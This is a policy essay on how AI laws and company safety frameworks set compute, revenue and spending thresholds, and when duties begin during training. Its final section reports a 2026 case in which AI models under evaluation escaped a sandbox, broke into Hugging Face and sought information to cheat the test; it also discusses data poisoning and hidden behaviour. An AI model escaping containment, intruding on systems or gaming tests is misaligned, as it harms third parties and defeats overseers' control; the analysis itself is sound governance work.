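6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

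That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of the American one.

DeepSeek reports that the training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It assumes a rent of $2 per GPU hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Almost all of this went on pre-training. Extending the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 GPU hours, and post-training took 5,000, or about $10,000. At that rent, DeepSeek could have done the whole run 17 times for less than $100 million.

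DeepSeek states that its figure for V3 excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what difference it makes. The figure also excludes salaries, because it covers only the rental price of chips. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of training V3 again, now that DeepSeek knows how, but a poor guide to what the company spent on learning how to do it.

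Data experiments before the final training run help a developer decide what its model will learn from. If the developer lets in bad material at that stage, the flaw originates in work that a threshold based on the final run's cost doesn't cover.

A narrow count is also easier to manipulate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide much of their work from regulators if they had to count only end-to-end training, without repeated computation or discarded branches, which are versions of the model that a developer trains for a while and then abandons. Suppose a company spends $60 million on abandoned versions and $70 million on the one it releases. A $100 million threshold would cover the model only if the abandoned versions count. The paper also recommends counting the computing used to prepare data and to run a "teacher" model whose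 outputs train another model, and allowing reasonable estimates.

A broader count requires deciding how much of an experiment's cost belongs to each model, which is difficult because one experiment may inform several models, including some that the company hasn't yet designed. Adding up everything the company spends on AI research avoids this problem.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

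Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, favour a spending threshold. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development towards broad, general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount as an example, and say that a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing.

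Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Rules that apply to one large model at a time can miss all of these risks.

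They similarly argue that if a developer uses a model with hidden bad behaviour to build its next models or monitor its own security, the problem can spread to systems that looked sound on their own. A duty that covers the whole company could at least require it to explain how it guards against this.

Rules triggered by a new model also need a definition of "new", which is awkward because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. SB 53 leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and whenever it makes a decision that substantially raises the risk. It would then matter little whether the company called a system a new model or an update.

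They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. A drug company's later actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, which is why American law regulates much of finance by regulating the institutions. AI systems that developers keep updating and running on their own computers seem closer to a bank's products. The comparison is weaker for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer no longer controls the copies.

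A spending threshold might also need revising less often. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and they expect these firms' budgets to change more slowly than training methods. Legislators without technical training would also find the budgets easier to follow.

A company could try to avoid such a test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking law does with companies under common control. With so few companies at the frontier, a suspicious reorganisation would be hard to hide.

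They think the largest developers would still need special rules if dangerous models from companies below the threshold became common, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical, and call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" at present. Their main example is DeepSeek, a small organisation whose models have been very influential. They point out that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by conventional measures such as staff numbers. A general size test can also cover an enormous company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

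Counting only AI research spending addresses the case of the enormous company but not that of DeepSeek. A $1 billion threshold exempts any developer that can build an important model for less, and V3's published cost isn't enough to tell whether DeepSeek's annual budget was above or below that figure. Spending is also hard for outsiders to check, especially at a private company. A large technology firm would have to separate its work on general-purpose AI from the rest of its research, which gives it some discretion over the figure it reports.

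The two positions are closer than they look. Bommasani and colleagues object mainly to customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might combine a compute threshold with a spending threshold and then regulate the company as a whole. The federal FRONTIER Act defines large developers in much the same way, but adds a revenue condition.

### Revenue

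Anthropic published suggestions for transparency rules in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* on 7 July 2025. Its examples of possible thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

SB 53 had no financial threshold at that point and covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Nine days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to exempt developers with revenue of $100 million or less, and it cited Anthropic for the figure. The amendment left out the spending test that Anthropic had suggested as an alternative. By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

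The committee presented the revenue test partly as a response to Bommasani and colleagues' warning that compute alone is an imperfect measure that reveals little about risk. This was an odd response, because the law would now cover only developers that met both the compute and revenue thresholds. The change could therefore only remove companies from the law, not add a dangerous model that the compute threshold had missed.

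The committee also wanted to spare start-ups, and the test suits that purpose better. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that a revenue or staff threshold may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage young companies. But according to a legislative finding printed in the same analysis, a threshold of 10^26 operations already "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If so, the start-ups that benefit have few customers but wealthy investors.

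Revenue has practical advantages as a threshold. Companies already calculate it for their accounts, and nobody has to decide which experiments belong to which model. Because affiliates' revenue counts too, a laboratory owned by a large corporation can't present itself as a small business. The law also covers only companies that develop a frontier model, so it doesn't burden a supermarket chain experimenting with a chatbot.

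The greatest weakness of a revenue threshold is that a developer may not know it is covered until after release, since most of the money from a model arrives once customers are using it. Bommasani and colleagues call the point when a developer can first know that a threshold applies to it the "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns how widely people use a model only after release. Bommasani and colleagues note that it is difficult to expect good governance of training data from a developer that discovers only after release that it is covered.

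### Two out of six

A proposed California ballot measure, number 25-0034, would combine several kinds of money. Its text, Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets six tests of size and requires a company to meet at least two:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development
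- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services
- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI

The company must also do substantial research in California and control a system that meets a capability threshold, which a new state commission would set. Until it did, a system would qualify if it exceeded 10^26 operations, passed at least three of five professional licensing exams, or worked alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours.

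A company needs to meet only two of the size tests, so one with no revenue could qualify through its investors' money and a single large training run. The measure exempts systems whose parameters are public under a fully open licence, although a covered company would have to assess such a system's risks before releasing it. A laboratory like DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters and has its main offices in China, would probably fall outside the measure.

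The measure goes beyond transparency, as the commission could delay some increases in a system's capabilities and revoke a company's annual certification (California's Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The Office expects the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which company fees would generally cover. The annual fee would be up to 0.5% of a company's revenue from California. In some cases it would depend on the company's research spending there instead, so a company without sales could still have to pay.

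The largest fines, however, would be up to 20% of California revenue, so they would do little to deter a company with no revenue there. The penalties on executives would matter more to such a company, and include up to $1 million per violation for certain knowing breaches and prison for some wilful ones.

### A company's first years

A growing company can owe full disclosure several years earlier or later depending on which test applies. Suppose a company raises $1.5 billion in its first year and spends $200 million on research. In the second year it spends $600 million, including about $300 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in the third year, when it takes in $80 million and spends $1.2 billion. Revenue reaches $700 million in the fourth year. The company has fewer than 500 staff and a valuation below $10 billion until the second year.

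| Test | When the company first meets it |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act: 10^26 operations and $100 million | Year 2 |
| Ballot measure 25-0034: two of six size tests | Year 2 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion in research spending, past or planned | Start of year 3 |
| Anthropic's examples: $1 billion in spending, or $100 million in revenue | Year 3 by spending, year 4 by revenue |
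| SB 53: $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Start of year 5 |

Under SB 53, the company owes only the lighter duties until the fifth year, about three years after it trained its first frontier model.

By then the company has had years to form habits. If its engineers did not record where the first training data came from, they may be unable to find out later, and they may well have used the same data in every model since. If too many employees could copy the parameters in the second year, a thief may already have them. If the company never tested its early models for hidden behaviour, it has nothing to compare the later ones with. Even the earliest tests in the table come too late to affect choices the company made in its first year.

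This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bommasani and colleagues point to the early internet, where initial design choices shaped what was possible for decades. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on hypothetical cases. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a serious failure at an AI developer that can be traced to habits it formed before it was large enough to fall under a disclosure law. That is not very reassuring, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and companies below the thresholds have little obligation to report what goes wrong. But companies also replace their data systems and tighten security as they grow, so they can correct early problems.

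A lower revenue threshold would make the company explain its security and testing sooner. But the framework California requires doesn't have to cover training data, so the company could still leave out its data practices, whether it published the framework in the second year or the fifth.

The usual reply is that compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on new firms. Suppose that writing a framework, keeping it up to date and documenting the assessments costs $1 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company with $20 million in annual revenue, but 0.2% for one with $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that burdens on small companies can make a market more concentrated, which would leave the largest developers with fewer competitors.

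Transparency duties may cost less than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it adds comparatively little cost. An independent audit would be a larger new expense. The argument about cost is strongest for a start-up that trains a $2 million model, since an extra $1 million a year could decide whether it survives, but a threshold of 10^26 operations already exempts that start-up. The company that revenue tests protect has just spent $300 million on a training run, and $1 million is a third of one percent of that.

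## Thresholds in companies' voluntary safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require of large developers began as voluntary documents. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

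In the first versions of their frameworks, all three companies planned to test again once a new model's compute reached a certain multiple of the last tested model's. The laws instead compare a model's total compute with a fixed number.

Companies needed a testing schedule because they had promised to act on the results. Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, on the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to stop training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place. That promise does little good if nobody notices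 in time, and serious tests are slow, partly because they often require fine-tuning the model first.

### Effective compute

The multiples referred to effective compute, which Anthropic defined as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Suppose the last model a company tested took 2 × 10^25 operations. Its next one takes 6 × 10^25, and better methods now get three times as much out of each operation. Then:

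3 (more compute) × 3 (better methods) = 9 times the effective compute

With the old methods, the company would have needed 1.8 × 10^26 operations to get the same result. Raw compute has only tripled, so a rule that required a new test at four times the *raw* compute would not apply. A rule set at four times the *effective* compute would apply. If the better methods help evenly throughout training, the model would reach that threshold after about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, less than halfway through the run. The American state laws count only the 6 × 10^25 operations actually used, so they do not cover the model.

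These multiples are realistic enough that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same two threes to illustrate an ordinary pace of progress.

A company can calculate its raw compute from chip-hours, but it has to infer the gain from better methods. Anthropic proposed to do this by tracking measures such as a model's prediction error on a fixed set of test text. Researchers plot how the error fell as compute grew under the old methods, then find how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model's error. In the example, the answer is 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the compute used for any model the company trained with the old methods, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

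Using effective compute removes one of the main attractions of compute as a legal trigger, which is that outsiders can check it. A cloud provider can check chip-hours but not an effective-compute figure, because that figure depends on the developer's choice of test text and baseline. Outside verification matters much less when a company is deciding when to test its own model.

### The first schedules

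Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would show warning signs well before a model became dangerous.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that warning signs should appear at 100. A test at 99 units finds nothing, and the next test comes at 396. Training compute can then grow by about half before the model reaches the danger level, which gives staff time to finish the tests. If the tests found warning signs and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down access to the model's parameters and consider deleting them.

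Anthropic's policy also covered the risk that a model could be stolen. A model counted as dangerous if someone could bring out a dangerous ability with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. It also counted if it was dangerous only partway through development, before Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval between tests. The company planned to test models before, during and after training, whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would test versions without safeguards, including some it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

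Google DeepMind chose to test after every sixfold increase in compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, describes the first trigger as a sixfold rise in computing power. A critical summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, specifies effective compute and adds that the tests were to have a buffer of at least six. If the buffer were exactly six, the schedule would leave almost no margin. In the example above, the next test after the one at 99 units would come at 594, and the model could become dangerous before testing was finished.

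If effective compute grew to 100 times that of a tested model, OpenAI's compute multiple would have required at least six more tests, Anthropic's at least three, and Google DeepMind's at least two, not counting any tests scheduled by time.

Few of these results had to reach the public quickly. Anthropic promised to share them promptly with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and to publish them after a model's release "where possible". OpenAI's safety team was to report every month to an internal advisory group, the company's leaders and the board. If a test in the middle of training revealed a danger, the company would therefore have known months before outsiders did.

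### From multiples to calendars and capabilities

Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule in October 2024. It kept the fourfold multiple but lengthened the other interval from three to six months of post-training improvements. According to the change log in the 2026 policy, the three-month interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how large a buffer should be.

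A complete rewrite followed in February 2026, and the version of July 2026 no longer uses a compute multiple as a trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
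- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute, but as a measure of how fast the whole field is progressing. One of the company's tests for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

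The change gave up one advantage of a compute multiple, which requires staff to test a model before anyone has judged how capable it is. A trigger that depends on a model being "significantly more capable" applies only after the company has made that judgement, and the 30 days for an internal model start only when Anthropic makes its determination. The regular report partly makes up for this because its date doesn't depend on a judgement. Public disclosure has improved, since the 2023 policy specified testing precisely but was vague about publication. The public version of a Risk Report can leave out sensitive material, but Anthropic must disclose each omission and share the full text with at least 200 employees.

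One of OpenAI's two current frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers the models that California's law defines as frontier models and those that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, so training compute matters through the legal thresholds, which are 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU. OpenAI tests these models before release. It may run lighter tests when it releases an update or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. Every six months, it decides whether the report on its most capable models needs updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month.

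The other document is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to models below them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds called tracked capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses it and applies proportionate safeguards before it gets to a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These levels serve a similar purpose to the old buffer, but the company defines them by what a model can do rather than by how much larger it is than the last one.

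| Company | Triggers in the first version | Main triggers in the 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute; every 3 months | A report every 3 to 6 months; a significantly more capable release; a riskier internal model |
| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute; a major algorithmic breakthrough | Under the Frontier Governance Framework: legal compute thresholds for scope, then release, a change in risk and a six-monthly check |
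| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute; every 3 months of fine-tuning | Tracked and critical capability levels |

### Seoul and the White House

Governments have also asked companies to make safety promises together. Anthropic, OpenAI and others made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies by then, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

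The Seoul commitments contain no compute figure. Each company promised to set its own threshold for when a model's risks would become intolerable, which it could define by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or other factors. The companies also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to be open about how they carried them out. They could still withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

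The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has fewer signatories. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms include no numerical threshold and no duty to publish. Under them, an auditor can report only to the board, whereas the Illinois law requires a published summary of each audit.

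The Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord are voluntary, and each applies only to the companies that agreed to it. Neither therefore needs a threshold to determine which companies it covers, but a company that doesn't agree has no obligations under it, however large its models are.

### What the companies' rules add

Relative triggers can apply where the laws do not. Under Anthropic's 2023 schedule, the model in the earlier example would have been tested partway through training, even though it would never have counted as a frontier model under California's law. A fixed threshold can also stop being informative once a company has passed it. A developer whose models all exceed 10^26 operations learns nothing when the next one does too, but a fourfold increase still gives it a reason to reassess.

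The multiples rarely trigger tests of small models, because they measure growth from a model that a company already considers large enough to test. Suppose a company whose last tested model took 2 × 10^25 operations trains another with 5 × 10^23, to generate training data for later models. Unless the company's methods have improved enormously, the small model will have far less than four times the old one's effective compute, so the multiple won't require a test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required no safeguards at its lowest level, which covered only models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018.

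The scheduled tests might not find the flaw anyway, because they were for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and a model can be weak at all of these and still have learned something harmful from its data. Anthropic's current policy includes a plan to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. But Anthropic lists this plan among its measures for AI that can automate research, which is the most demanding of the policy's capability thresholds. In its recommendations for other developers, Anthropic says that whoever decides which companies must analyse their risks should try to spare the smaller ones.

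The companies can also rewrite their promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It now commits to delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it is about to build an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the result may be less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises.

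OpenAI similarly says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Revisions can also strengthen a framework, as Google DeepMind's earlier capability levels probably do. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Between February and July 2026 the company issued five versions of the policy, one of which let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

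California's disclosure rule makes changes to a company's safety framework visible, but the law sets no minimum frequency for testing. A company can test half as often and still comply if it writes the change into its framework and publishes its reasons.

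## When the duty begins during a model's development

The EU and California laws fix some of the dates that a company would otherwise choose in its own testing schedule. Some duties begin when a company plans a training run, and others begin when the run passes a threshold. Most duties to publish begin only when the company releases the model.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train its first frontier model and sell it in both Europe and California. The run will take 2 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. To keep the dates simple, this example uses a constant rate of 2 × 10^24 operations a day, although real runs slow down or stop when chips fail. That rate would require about 58,000 H100 chips at the speed assumed earlier.

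### Before the run starts

Work on the model begins months earlier, with its data. Staff download web pages, license books and news archives, remove duplicates, and filter out pages they consider worthless or harmful. They then train small trial models on different mixtures of data to see which works best. Twenty trials of 10^22 operations each would use 2 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the planned run.

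SB 53 requires nothing of the company at this stage. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a model's compute total includes its original training run and any later modifications, so separate trial models don't seem to count toward it. Each trial is also a tenth of the size at which the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

One European duty does affect data collection. The developer's copyright policy must follow EU law, which lets publishers opt out of having their work mined for data. The duty applies to models that a company puts on the market, but a developer that ignored the opt-outs while downloading pages can't fix that by writing a policy later, so it has to respect them from the start. This protects authors and publishers, but it doesn't keep out material that someone has planted on a website in the hope that a developer will collect it.

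The next European duty is to notify the Commission. A developer must do this within two weeks of the time a model meets the 10^25 threshold, or of the time "it becomes known that it will be met". If the company knows three weeks before training starts, the early end of Erben and colleagues' estimate, the notice is due a week before the start. If it knows only one week ahead, the notice is due a week into training. Officials can therefore learn about the model very early, but they learn mainly its expected size, and by then the company has already chosen the data.

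Under California's wording, the duty starts slightly later. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. On an ordinary reading, a company that has only rented the chips, approved the budget and filtered the data has not initiated training. It becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the training run if it intends to pass that threshold.

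The company in the example becomes a large frontier developer at the same moment, because its revenue in the previous year was above $500 million. It must then have a published framework and follow it, and the section requiring the framework gives no grace period. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

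### During the run

The model passes 10^23 operations after 72 minutes, 10^25 at the end of day 5 and 10^26 at the end of day 50. A lower threshold would change little for a run of this size. If California cut its figure to 10^23 and attached a duty to crossing it, the duty would begin almost 50 days sooner, but still 72 minutes after training started and months after the company selected its data. A duty attached to the company's intention to cross the threshold would begin even earlier, with the threshold still at 10^26. The case for a lower threshold rests on smaller models, which never reach 10^26 operations.

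The European presumption of systemic risk applies on day 5. The Act requires the developer to assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is unclear how much testing the Commission could demand on day 6, or from a company that never sold the model.

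California has a similar uncertainty. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, and the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the company loses control of the half-built model on day 20, after 4 × 10^25 operations, and someone is hurt. The company is already a frontier developer because it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but on a strict reading it has no frontier model until day 50 and so has nothing to report. The definition of a frontier developer suggests that a model counts from the start of training, since otherwise nobody could "initiate the training of" a frontier model. This reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting the incident could still argue for the strict one.

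### After the run

Post-training adds to the total. If the company uses another 4 × 10^25 operations for it, the total rises to 2.4 × 10^26, but the model was already well over the thresholds, so the addition doesn't change its status.

The company might then use the model internally for several months, perhaps to write software or generate data for the next model. SB 53 imposes some duties during this period. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

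The transparency report comes later, because it depends on deployment. Under the Act, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Use by the company's own employees doesn't count either, however extensive, so a company that kept its best model in-house permanently would never have to publish a transparency report about it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises company lawyers to identify every use that might count as deployment, which suggests that the boundary isn't always obvious.

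When the company finally sells the model, most of the paperwork falls due together. The table assumes release on day 200.

| Point in development | Operations so far | EU | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and trial models | None that count | Copyright opt-outs affect what the company may collect | None |
| Company knows the planned size | 0 | Two weeks to notify the Commission | None |
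| Day 1, training starts | 0 | None new | Framework; ban on misleading statements |
| 72 minutes | 10^23 | Indicative mark for a general-purpose model | None new |
| End of day 5 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | None new |
| End of day 50 | 10^26 | None new | Incident reports apply on any reading |
| Internal use, days 121 to 199 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Disputable before the model reaches the market | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports |
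| Release, day 200 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content | Transparency report |

Each kind of trigger has a practical weakness. A duty that depends on intention starts early, but the company controls the intention and outsiders can't see it. Suppose a company plans to stop training on day 45, at 9 × 10^25 operations, but decides on day 40 to continue to 2 × 10^26. SB 53 would not have applied to it for the first 40 days, although the chips were doing the same work as if it had planned the larger run from the start. Crossing a threshold is easier to prove, because chip-hours leave records, but by then the developer has made many of the choices that matter. A release is public, but a company can delay it for as long as it likes.

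### Can a later record describe an earlier choice?

A report due at a model's release can still cover the earlier stages of its development, which is the best answer to the complaint about timing. Companies file annual accounts after the year has ended, but the accounts cover the whole year, and a company that knows it will have to file them keeps its receipts. A developer that expects to document its training data at release likewise has a reason to keep records from the day it starts collecting the data.

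The EU requires fairly detailed technical documentation of the months before the training run. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must at least cover the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and what the developer did to detect unsuitable sources. The developer must also explain the main design choices in training and the reasons for them. An official who asked for the file could find out, for example, that the company took a third of its data from a single unvetted collection, or that it never checked for planted material.

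The same official would learn much less from California's reports. The standard transparency report contains nothing about data or training. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but these could reveal a flaw from the data only if an assessment happened to find it. AB 2013, the state's separate law on training-data summaries, fills some of this gap, but that duty also depends on making a system available to the public, according to the California Legislature's digest of existing law. SB 53's only record-keeping rule is that a developer that redacts something from a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule doesn't cover the training data or notes about how the developer chose it.

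The comparison with accounts fails when the developer doesn't know about the problem. Suppose someone plants 300 web pages of about 1,000 tokens each in a collection of 15 trillion tokens. The planted material is 300,000 tokens, or 0.000002% of the data. A truthful record would describe a large web crawl from which the developer removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and its wording would be the same with or without the planted pages. If harmful behaviour learned this way can survive later training, the developer might release the model with complete and accurate documentation without knowing that anything was wrong.

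Records are more useful once someone suspects a particular flaw. If a security researcher finds the planted pages a year later, a developer that kept a list of every page could check within hours whether it had trained on them, and which of its models had used the same collection. A short description of the data wouldn't be enough for this check. Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Staff could test these to see whether the bad behaviour was present on day 20 or appeared only on day 60, and so narrow down which data caused it.

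A developer that did not save a checkpoint can recover it only by repeating the training. Recreating the model as it stood on day 20 would take 4 × 10^25 operations, cost about $54 million to $83 million at the prices given earlier, and require the same data in the same order. A requirement to document training at release therefore covers early decisions reasonably well, but it preserves early evidence only if the developer had some reason to keep it. Even then, someone has to examine that evidence, and the EU file stays with the developer until the AI Office asks for it.

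*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, describes the Act as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Companies don't have to say anything about early training, so public bodies in California have little about it to check.

### A break-in during testing

In July 2026 a real case tested the California law. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack computers, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), citing OpenAI's preliminary account, reports that the models got online through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. They then combined further flaws with login credentials to enter the systems of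 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and obtained information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) describes another as a more capable pre-release model, while Diario TI calls it an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Reports also disagree on how many models were involved. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* counts two, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three.

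An AI broke into another company without any person telling it to. California officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's new law on AI catastrophes, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED likewise reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

The reporting threshold is the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which is a separate test from the amount of training compute. Using the word "threshold" for both can lead people to blame the 10^26 figure. The reporting gap has at least three possible explanations: the models might have used too little compute, the incident might not have done enough harm, or the law might not cover models still in development. Each would require a different amendment.

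### Which part of California's test failed

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with what is publicly known about the break-in.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No reported harm near that scale |
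| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control; no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the episode must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Loss of control describes the event best, because the models left the closed environment OpenAI had put them in. The only element plainly missing is an injury. An attack on a company's servers will rarely injure anyone, though it might if the servers belonged to a hospital or controlled a power station. Without an injury, an AI system could break into one company after another, and none of the break-ins would be reportable as a loss of control.

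Lawmakers chose this limit when they narrowed the bill in 2025. The California Assembly (2025) still described the aim of the reporting system as tracking "severe or high-risk events". The break-in was surely a high-risk event, but the amended definition depends mostly on how much harm has already happened.

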